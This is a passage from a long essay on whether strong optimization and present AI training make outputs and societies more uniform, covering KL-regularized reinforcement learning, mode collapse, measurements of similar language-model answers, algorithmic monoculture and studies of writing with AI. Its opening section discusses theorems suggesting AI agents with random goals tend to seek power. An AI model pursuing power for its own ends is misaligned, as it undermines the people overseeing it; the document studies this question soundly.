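Later work has extended the theorems and found limits to them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) drops the requirement that agents be optimal and covers any decision-maker that designers can retarget toward different outcomes by changing its parameters. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) allows any utility function over final outcomes. If one choice makes available every gamble that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to pick the first. If the larger set of gambles extends beyond the smaller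 one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to pick the first.

Real choices seldom have that form, because most actions close some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney concludes that an observer often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The theorems are more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, so strength does matter. Such control would be useful to an agent for almost any goal, whereas a weak agent's behaviour depends more on what it wants.

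### A slight bias toward predictable choices

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, is more sceptical about power-seeking but finds a bias that bears on predictability. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires, meaning that each possible course of history is assigned a value independently of the others. Such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, but when it has three or more to choose from, it is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance.

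This is because an act's expected utility is an average over its possible results. If an act could lead to any of four histories with equal probability, high and low values will partly cancel out, and the average will usually be middling. The value of an act that leads to one history for certain isn't averaged in this way, so it is more likely to be extreme, and its standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) is twice as large. The certain act is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the most predictable has a 38% chance of being chosen, and the others have 33% and 29%.

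This counts against the strictest version of the view that only the objective matters, because the bias appears even when nobody has built in a preference for order. The bias is modest, though, and we can infer little from it about any particular objective. Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving itself would delay the delivery.

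Both kinds of result also depend on treating objectives as random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good objective, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Designers' choices could make narrowing rarer or more common than the theorems imply.

### Why expected utility never favours a lottery for its own sake

Changing the utilities can make an optimizer value variety, tolerate variance or protect other people's options. It can't make an expected utility maximizer prefer a lottery to every one of its possible results, because a lottery's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of those results' utilities, whatever the shape of the utility function.

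Critics of the economist John Harsanyi thought his approach missed something about fairness. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states his theorem for a case where individual and moral evaluations both follow expected utility theory. Given a principle that ties moral evaluation to what is better for individuals, one prospect is then better than another exactly when the sum of the individuals' utilities is higher for it. In the version in *utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, that principle is strong Pareto, under which one gamble is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. A further premise requires impartiality between people.

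In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected with a case like this one. Two children, Ana and Ben, want the last place at a school. Getting it is worth 1 to either child, and missing out is worth 0.

| Decision | Ana's expected utility | Ben's expected utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the place to Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Give the place to Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

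Under Harsanyi's rule, the three options are equally good. Diamond thought that society should strictly prefer the coin toss, since it gives each child a fair chance. Harsanyi replied that society should be at least as rational as its members, and so should obey the same axioms.

One way to accommodate Diamond is to describe the outcomes in more detail. "Ana gets the place after a fair toss" can then have a higher utility than "Ana gets the place because an official chose her", which makes the toss the better choice under expected utility theory. Another is to let a chance be worth more to a person than its probability times the prize. If a chance p of getting the place is worth √p, the toss gives each child 0.71, for a sum of 1.41, while handing the place to one of them gives a sum of 1.

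The dispute affects what designers would ask of an AI. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more. It argues that designers who feel that equality needs an extra term should distrust that intuition before giving up the theorem's axioms. An AI built on that advice, with utilities defined only over who gets what, would see no merit in a fair procedure. It would treat an election over school policies as a lottery that is never better than the best policy on offer.

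### Objectives that score a whole distribution

Reinforcement learning researchers have built agents whose objectives are not linear in this way. In the standard setup, each state has a fixed reward, and an agent's expected score is

r · d = Σ r(s) × d(s)

where d(s) is the share of time it can expect to spend in state s. Only the average matters, so there is always a best policy that involves no randomness. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study agents that maximize a concave function of the whole distribution, one that bends downward like the square root. Entropy is an example. In their smallest case there is one state and two actions, and the agent maximizes the entropy of its choice. The only optimal policy is to take each action half the time. Being certain of either action is strictly worse,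 so this objective does value the spread itself.

No fixed set of rewards can reproduce that preference in general, so the rewards have to change as the agent learns. Lin and colleagues' algorithm estimates how often the agent currently visits each state, then sets each state's reward by how much a little more time there would improve the objective. For entropy, that reward is log2(1/d(s)), apart from a constant. A state that takes up half the agent's time has a reward of 1, and one that takes up a thousandth has a reward of about 10. As the agent spends more time in a neglected state, the reward for that state falls. This is nearly the reverse of how the surprise-minimizing agents were rewarded, since they received more reward in familiar states.

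An objective that rewards spread must specify which kind of spread to reward, as Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) show in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. One version averages the agent's visits to each state over many runs and measures the entropy of that average. The other measures the entropy of each run and averages the results. In a test world with three states and six steps, the first version produced an agent that acted at random in every state, and some of its runs visited the states unevenly. The second produced an agent that used no randomness, kept track of where it had been, and divided every run evenly among the states.

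In the ten-town example, a national coin toss fully satisfies the first version. Over many repetitions, each system is chosen half the time, but all ten towns in a country always get the same one. The second version would favour a fixed split, with five towns using each system. A designer who wanted variety within the world but chose the first formula could therefore get a series of uniform countries.

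Mutti and colleagues also show that an agent can pursue the second version with ordinary rewards if it treats its entire history as its current state. This resembles adding the coin toss to the description of Ana's outcome, because in both cases a richer description lets expected utility capture something it previously left out. But a richer description also means there are more possibilities to describe. Ten years of the ten towns already allow 1,024^10 histories, or about 10^30.

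Even an entropy objective rewards only variety that its designers record. Lin and colleagues describe a version that groups states and rewards spread across the groups, so differences within a group don't count. They also describe penalties for visiting a state more or less often than set limits allow. Such limits could guarantee a minimum share for each kind of school, but someone would have to list the kinds. If an agent spreads its visits through its own random choices, nobody else has a say in where it goes.

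### Which objectives people are likely to write

These examples refute the claim that strong optimization must narrow the world whatever its objective. The remaining dispute is whether the objectives people are likely to specify would narrow it because of their shape and what they leave out.

Many familiar objectives favor predictability or uniformity. Quotas, deadlines and quality standards penalize misses, which gives an optimizer a reason to reduce variance. Instructions to maximize profit or test scores are often linear, so an optimizer can end up putting all its resources into an option that is only slightly better than the others. Designers could instead write in diminishing returns, minimum shares or penalties for taking choices away from others, and nothing in the mathematics prevents a strong optimizer from respecting them.

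Omissions are harder to fix, because the right curve doesn't protect kinds of life or art that nobody thought to list. A stronger optimizer is also more likely to find another use for the resources they need.

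## The view that today's training methods cause the narrowing

Researchers can test these arguments on language models, because they know a good deal about the models' objectives and can sample their answers thousands of times. Those answers are often strikingly alike. Some researchers blame a few technical choices in training, rather than optimization in general or anything people deeply want. These choices are how to score answers, how strongly to hold a model near its starting point, and which examples to have it imitate. If these researchers are right, developers could restore the variety by choosing differently, without making the models weaker.

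A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This base model can continue almost any kind of writing but is unreliable at answering questions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from the score each one receives. The score may come from a program that checks a mathematical result, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts human preferences.

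### How reward changes the odds

Developers often don't want a model to put all its probability on the top-scoring answers, since a model that chases a score too hard can lose its fluency. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with:

J(π) = E_π[R(y)] − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability before this stage of training, R(y) is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective is

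π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward: R(y) = β × [log π*(y) − log π_ref(y) + log Z]. Putting this into the objective cancels the π_ref terms and leaves

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π*)

The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) explains that maximizing reward with this penalty is therefore the same as matching a particular distribution of answers, π*. This distribution has the same exponential form as Wentworth's model of the world, but here the KL penalty makes an exact match the best available result.

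For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

A reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.01 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, the same gap multiplies them by more than 10^43. If the rewards are equal, the multiplier is 1 for any β, so the starting odds do not change.

Suppose a model that has to name a tree starts out with oak at 60%, maple at 30% and baobab at 10%.

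| Rewards for oak, maple, baobab | β | Oak | Maple | Baobab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | any | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.01 | 99.997% | 0.002% | 0.001% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 1 | 0.1 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 1 | 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 99.96% |

When baobab has a slightly higher reward, oak, the familiar answer, remains the most likely until the penalty strength β falls below about 0.056. Baobab then overtakes it, and as β falls further, baobab gets nearly all the probability. The three trees share the probability somewhat evenly only in a narrow range of β between these extremes.

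GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with the weak penalties developers commonly use, the correct solution to the training problem has one dominant answer. Even a perfect optimizer with unlimited computing power would therefore end up with one. Where all correct answers earn the same reward, as in much mathematical training, no setting of the penalty strength β makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

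Researchers disagree about whether another penalty would help. The KL divergence isn't symmetric, so developers can measure the distance from the new model to the old one or from the old one to the new, and many expected the second version to preserve more answers. After reinforcement learning, models commonly become more likely to solve a problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes this to the neglect of alternatives to the usual version. GX-Chen and colleagues found that either direction can produce varied or collapsed results. In their analysis, the strength of the penalty, the sizes of the rewards and the starting probabilities matter more than the direction.

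### Changing the target

The odds formula also suggests a repair, which GX-Chen and colleagues call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer first sets a threshold for a good enough answer. Among the answers above it, the algorithm picks the one that was likeliest under the starting model and uses it as an anchor, z. Every good answer y then receives the reward

R̄(y) = R(z) + β × (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

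Rarer answers get larger bonuses, exactly large enough to cancel their lower starting probabilities. If all three trees count as good and β is 0.01, oak keeps its reward, maple gains 0.007 and baobab gains 0.018. Each tree then ends up with a third of the probability.

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model to output either 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both equally. With ordinary training, every run but one collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already produced more often. With MARA, many runs still produced the two numbers about equally often and also learned the required format.

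The gains were smaller on real requests for creative writing. The starting model gave about 4.0 distinct kinds of answer per request, two standard methods gave 3.9 or 4.0, and two versions of MARA gave 4.1 and 4.6. MARA's answers also scored higher with a reward model not used in training. But on average they differed in meaning no more than the standard methods' answers, and less than the starting model's, possibly because MARA equalizes the probability of individual answers rather than ideas. If twenty phrasings of one metaphor and one phrasing of another score well with the reward model, giving each phrasing equal probability still makes the first metaphor twenty times as likely.

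MARA changes the optimizer's objective but not its strength, so its successes support the view that the objective determines whether outputs narrow. Using it also requires a new decision from the developer, who must say which answers are good enough to deserve equal treatment.

### A feedback loop during training

The formula for π* describes where training ends if it succeeds completely. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study the route instead. They consider an agent that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and improves its expected reward by small continuous steps, with no penalty. Write p_i for the probability of outcome i, and a_i for its advantage, which is its reward minus the agent's current average reward. They prove that

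d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

The probabilities on the right-hand side create a feedback loop. An outcome that the agent already chooses often receives a larger push, which makes the agent choose it even more often. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable for any agent that maximizes expected return, and that it can occur even when rewards are equal.

The equation does not fully support that conclusion. If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero, so both terms are zero and only the randomness of sampling could change the odds. The loop does operate between two equally good outcomes as long as worse ones remain. Suppose two right answers earn 1 and have probabilities of 50% and 30%, while wrong answers earn 0 and make up the other 20%. The average reward is 0.8, both right answers have an advantage of 0.2, and the log odds move toward the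 more common one at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04. If wrong answers fall to 2% and the right ones keep their proportions, the rate drops to about 0.005, so the drift slows as the agent makes fewer mistakes.

The theorem also doesn't cover an agent trained with a KL penalty, because that agent is no longer maximizing expected return alone. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best solution with a penalty gives every answer some probability if the starting model did. This guarantee is weak in practice. In the third row of the table, baobab's probability is above zero but only about 1 in 130,000. Even so, with the penalty, equally rewarded answers keep their starting odds relative to each other in the best solution. Without it, any split between them earns the same return, and the details of training determine which split the agent reaches.

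Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling. A rare success then counts for more than a common one, which removes the loop. In their model, training can settle where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. They tested it with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers and favours those that score above the group's average.

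One test used a grid in which an agent starts in a corner, moves outward and can stop at any point. The two-dimensional version has four equally good regions. Agents trained with ordinary GRPO went almost entirely to one region, while those trained with the corrected version found all four. The distance between the agent's distribution of endpoints and the ideal one fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with sixteen good regions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

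The correction improved results on puzzles in which several hypotheses fit the same evidence. On puzzles about cause and effect, a language model's samples covered 44% of the valid hypotheses instead of 16%. On reconstructing three-dimensional structures, coverage rose from 32% to 90%.

Making each answer's probability proportional to its reward is a strange goal for open-ended writing, however, because a thousand poor answers that each earned 0.1 would together be a hundred times as likely as one excellent answer that earned 1. The method also has to estimate how often each outcome occurs, which is easy for points on a grid but hard for essays, since no two are identical. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become noisy when there are many possible outcomes.

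### Small preferences with large effects

In both accounts, much depends on the scores, which for open-ended questions usually come from people comparing answers. The standard reward model sets the gap between two answers' scores equal to the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55% of raters prefer answer A and 45% prefer B, the gap is log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Suppose the starting model gave the two answers equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 55% of the time, the same as the share of raters who liked it. With β = 0.1, it gives A 88% of the time. With β = 0.01, it gives B about once in 500 million tries. A small β therefore turns a slight majority among raters into near certainty in the model's answers, although nothing in the training marked B as a bad answer.

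*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examined how reward models score answers of similar quality. The study collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, and 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed about which answer in a pair was better. Reward model scores matched the average human rating less well for answers that people rated about equally, and less well again where raters disagreed. Training on such scores favours one answer over another that people like just as much, and the exponential then enlarges the error.

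The errors would be especially damaging if they favoured typical text. Readers may slightly prefer familiar wording because it is easier to take in. Suppose their preference adds ε × log π_ref(y) to the reward, so that the commonest answers get the highest scores. Among answers that are otherwise equally good, the best model is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + ε/β)

If ε equals β, training squares the starting probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so the probabilities of the three trees go from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%. If ε is five times β, oak reaches 98%. This would narrow a model's answers even if raters shared no opinions except about style. Jiang and colleagues' ratings show that reward models score comparable answers unevenly, but they don't test whether typical answers score higher.

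### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues also made the best-known measurement of the outputs themselves. They gathered 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot, picked 100, and had each of more than 70 models answer every question 50 times. They reported results for 25 of the models in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored the similarity of answers by how closely their embeddings pointed in the same direction, with identical answers scoring 1.

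When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models' answers to the same question were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two models from the same company wrote identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. For their main example, Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and plotted the answers in two dimensions. They saw just two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a small one around "time is a weaver".

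In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using some of the original answers and 750 new ones about time from 15 newer models. They had a language model record what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the new answers. The 36 other comparisons each appeared in far fewer. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, and the rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Many of the rarer comparisons came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, 85% used the river. Schaeffer and colleagues reject the description of two clusters, but their count supports the underlying complaint that one idea dominates. Time was an unusually favourable example for that complaint, though, because answers about it were among the least varied of the twelve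 topics they tried.

Their second, more serious objection is that two answers to the same question share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded the 0.8 threshold. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported would therefore appear between any two answers to the same question. But the original pairs exceeded the threshold two to three times as often, so sharing a question doesn't explain all of the similarity.

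Neither team could say how varied people's answers to the same questions would be. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, for example, and people might use it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids both problems. It asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees or tools, and to "pick a word". Each model answered up to eight times. One-word answers can be matched directly, so the comparison needs no embeddings. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

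For 20 of the categories, psychologists had already recorded what people say first. The models' answers were more concentrated than the people's in 18 of them. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. Among people, 31% named oak as their first tree and 14% named orange as their first fruit, while models named orange 3 times in 828. The clearest exception was countries, where two thirds of the people, who were American students, named their own country.

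The comparison is imperfect because the students, questioned around 2004, were listing as many examples as they could, whereas each model gave a single word. The students were also a narrow group, and a broader population would probably have given more varied answers, widening the gap between people and models. The comparison is still the strongest evidence that models' answers are more alike than people's, though it covers only the simplest kind of answer.

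The models also tend to agree on second choices. When they didn't name ketchup as a condiment, they named mustard 91% of the time. Someone who consults a second assistant for a fresh idea may get only the alternative that most models give.

### What a different prompt can recover

If the variety is still in the model, users might get it back by asking differently. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to make unusual words more likely, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that developers would have to change the training. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other remedies, and tested five new wordings of the request for a metaphor.

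All five made the answers more spread out by most measures. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling images, which more than tripled one measure of how many directions the pooled answers varied in. Under the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the labelling model could classify fewer answers. Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish whether the unusual metaphors were good.

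Parikh found a similar limit. Asking 44 models for an unusual fruit instead of just a fruit raised the number of different answers from 4 to 12. But 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so the request mostly replaced one common answer with another.

### Which stage of training narrows the answers

The mathematics of reward suggests that most of the loss of diversity would happen during reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested this on Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a version after each training stage. They sampled 16 answers per question on 15 tasks, from arithmetic to story writing, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a share of the base model's diversity.

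| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Trained to answer directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning applied straight to the base model | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation. The reasoning version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two other models, and it became similarly narrow. The direct version started from that model, then regained some variety by studying examples from a broader set of sources. Reinforcement learning reduced variety only a little, even though the developers trained the reasoning version with no KL penalty, the setting where Sinha and colleagues' feedback loop should be unrestrained. Training runs of ordinary length may end before the loop has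 had much effect.

Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it consisted of wrong answers. A base model that gives ten different wrong answers to an arithmetic problem is more varied than a model that always gives the right one. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the lost diversity was a real narrowing among correct answers, but on one set of programming problems only 38% was. The trade-off is harder in story writing. An AI judge preferred the two fully trained versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but 16 of their stories were about as varied as 2.6 completely different ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model. Reinforcement learning alone kept the variety, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time.

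Parikh also traced the one-word answers through training. In the largest Olmo model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 57% at the end of training. Two smaller families also changed most during supervised fine-tuning. But when Parikh had the base models rank the popular answers, they already put the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories. They had learned that ranking from text largely written by people, and fine-tuning made their answers follow it far more consistently.

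Repeating common words doesn't fully explain this. If models had picked among the observed answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text, the favourites would have made up about 12% of the answers on average, instead of 63%.

These results broaden the case against present training methods but weaken the case against reward in particular. A model can narrow by imitating two teachers, without any search for high-scoring outcomes, so this narrowing is weak evidence about what strong optimizers do. The results also suggest that the choice of example answers may matter more than repairs to reinforcement learning such as MARA.

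If a model's strength made its answers uniform, newer models should resemble one another more. In Parikh's census, successive GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional, but several of the latest Claude models became less so. Once Parikh separated small models from large ones, no clear trend across the major companies remained. Two DeepSeek models built on the same base allow a sharper comparison. Parikh measured, in bits, how improbable each model's answers were among those of all the others. The earlier DeepSeek model scored 1.6 and the later one 3.2, which made it one of the three least conventional models in the census. Only the training after the base stage can explain that difference, though much of it came from the later model's looser sampling.

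### When a model can no longer take another side

A narrow default would matter less if the model could still adopt a different view on request. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training damages that ability. They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values, such as putting the individual or the group first. They trained copies of three models toward one side or the other, saved versions at intervals, and asked those versions new questions.

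The models soon gave the trained side's answer to nearly every new question, including questions about family and work, which the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer from the opposite side. Weakening the KL penalty made this decline worse under both methods that used one. In most failures, the models could no longer recognize which of two answers expressed the other view. They rarely refused to answer. Some could still argue for that view in their own words after they stopped choosing it from a list, but this ability later declined too.

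Training the models only to recognize which side each answer belonged to restored much of the lost ability and mostly left their default views unchanged. So a model can lean strongly one way and still represent the other side competently, if developers train for both. Dierking and colleagues also propose setting a target for how often a model's answers express each view, then maximizing reward while keeping the mix close to that target. In their experiments, this raised reward on one value and moved the mix of views on another closer to the target. Someone has to choose the target mix, as with MARA's threshold.

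Deliberately one-sided training is harsher than what companies normally do, because they train for many aims at once. The experiment shows that post-training can destroy a model's ability to represent a disagreement, but not how often commercial training does so.

### From uniform answers to a uniform world

Models tend to give the same few answers to the same bare question, and post-training causes much of that concentration. How far this narrows the world depends on what people do with the answers. Suppose each of the ten town councils asks an assistant which schools to run, and it recommends common schools 95% of the time. If every council follows the advice it gets, the chance that two towns differ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 10%. If the councils treat the advice as one opinion among several, the towns may stay as varied as they were.

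Identical answers can even help preserve differences. If an assistant told every council to ask the town's parents, the ten towns could still make ten different decisions. Real councils would also describe their own circumstances, and a model that adapted its advice to them would give varied answers even if it always answered the same question the same way.

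## Whether AI makes people more alike and more predictable

Uniform answers from AI systems matter for politics only if they change what people write, believe or do. This could happen in two ways. Many people who rely on the same few systems may become more alike without anyone intending it. If a company scores a system on how well it predicts people or holds their attention, the system can also score better when those people become easier to predict.

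People can become more predictable without becoming more alike. Suppose every reader of a news app clicks on left-wing and right-wing stories equally often. Nobody can predict a reader's next click better than chance, so each click has 1 bit of entropy. If half the readers come to choose left-wing stories 95% of the time, and the other half choose right-wing stories just as often, the entropy of each reader's clicks falls to 0.29 bits per click. The readers are now far more predictable and far less alike. An election between the two camps could still be close, but arguments would change few votes.

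### When many decision-makers use one algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a region that grows a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even when no comparable shock occurs.

In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. Rankings contain random errors, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's likelihood by 0.5 for recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. Recruiters then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The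 table shows the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 2.236 instead of 2.241. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second set of recruiters might have caught the mistake. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% with separate recruiters.

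The loss here is tiny. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, there is always a more accurate algorithm that traps the firms in this way, but their proof doesn't show that the loss is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves an upper limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

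*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studies outcome homogenization, in which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker they meet. It measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were unrelated. If three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants and their errors are unrelated, all three will wrongly refuse 0.1% of applicants. If they all wrongly refuse the same people, that share rises to 10% and the score is 100, although each lender's error rate is still 10%.

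Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing training data or a pretrained model raises this score. Systems trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often than systems trained on different examples from the same source, although the two sets of systems had nearly identical error rates. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss it. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs of faces, systems built on one shared model failed the same people less often than systems trained from scratch.

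Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the argument that monoculture shuts more people out of work. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job however many algorithms the firms use. They take more seriously the objection that using one algorithm wastes information, because varied algorithms can correct each other's errors and try out unfamiliar kinds of candidates. They argue that a single system combining the varied algorithms could do at least as well, but are unsure whether anyone could build it.

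Their defence depends on a fixed number of places. Opinions and policies have no similar protection, because no rule reserves a place for the ones that a shared adviser rates poorly.

### What happens when people write with AI

Most of the evidence on people themselves comes from studies of writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

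Readers rated stories 5.4% more novel than unaided ones when the writers had access to one AI idea, and 8.1% more novel when they had access to five. The least creative writers gained most. But the aided stories were also more similar to one another, by 0.87 points on a scale of 0 to 100 with one idea and 0.72 with five, or roughly a tenth of the range of scores among the unaided stories. So the help could benefit each writer while giving readers a less varied collection. The study's design made this fairly likely, because the AI supplied the premise, which does most to distinguish one very short story from another.

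Other experiments on creative tasks mostly had similar results. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. In the studies that measured the diversity of ideas, AI help lowered it by 0.86 standard deviations on average, which is a large effect for an experiment of this kind.

Results for student essays are less consistent. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write about 500 words on it. About 70% of the students allowed to use AI did so, and a detector attributed 22 percentage points more of that group's text to AI than of the other group's. Yet the average similarity between essays was nearly the same, at 0.788 without access to AI and 0.003 higher with it.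 A week later, when everyone wrote without AI, there was still no difference in similarity between the groups.

These students more often asked the AI to explain concepts than to write for them, which may be why their essays stayed varied. The measure may also have missed an effect, because all the students on a topic received the same introductory reading, and essays on one topic have similar embeddings anyway. A single similarity score also combines properties that *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) separates: how many kinds of idea there are, how evenly they occur and how far apart they are.

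Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, looked at ideas more directly. People wrote two five-minute essays, either alone, with Claude or ChatGPT, or with both assistants in different roles. For creative essays, one commented on imagination and the other on structure. A language model extracted each essay's main points, and the researchers measured how similar these were across the 247 people who produced usable work. Similarity was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

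The rise with one assistant is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between one assistant and two could be due to chance. The two assistants also had specialized roles, so it's unclear from the experiment whether the second model or the division of labour helped. People with two assistants were also the most likely to feel overwhelmed or confused.

The wording of a request can affect uniformity as much as the number of assistants does. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays under three instructions. A plain request to improve the essays raised the weakest third from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale of how well the paragraphs connect, and the strongest third from 3.5 to 4.1, which nearly erased the difference between them. It also cut the variance in depth of argument by about half, but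 an instruction to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments raised that variance by 89%. No students took part in the rewriting and another model did the scoring, so the experiment shows how the tool changes text rather than how students think.

### Choices people leave to the machine

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed code from 61,565 submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve the same machine-learning problem. Programs that use random numbers often need an arbitrary starting value, called a seed. Many programmers pick 42, a joke from a comic novel by Douglas Adams. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in late 2022 to 92% by May 2026.

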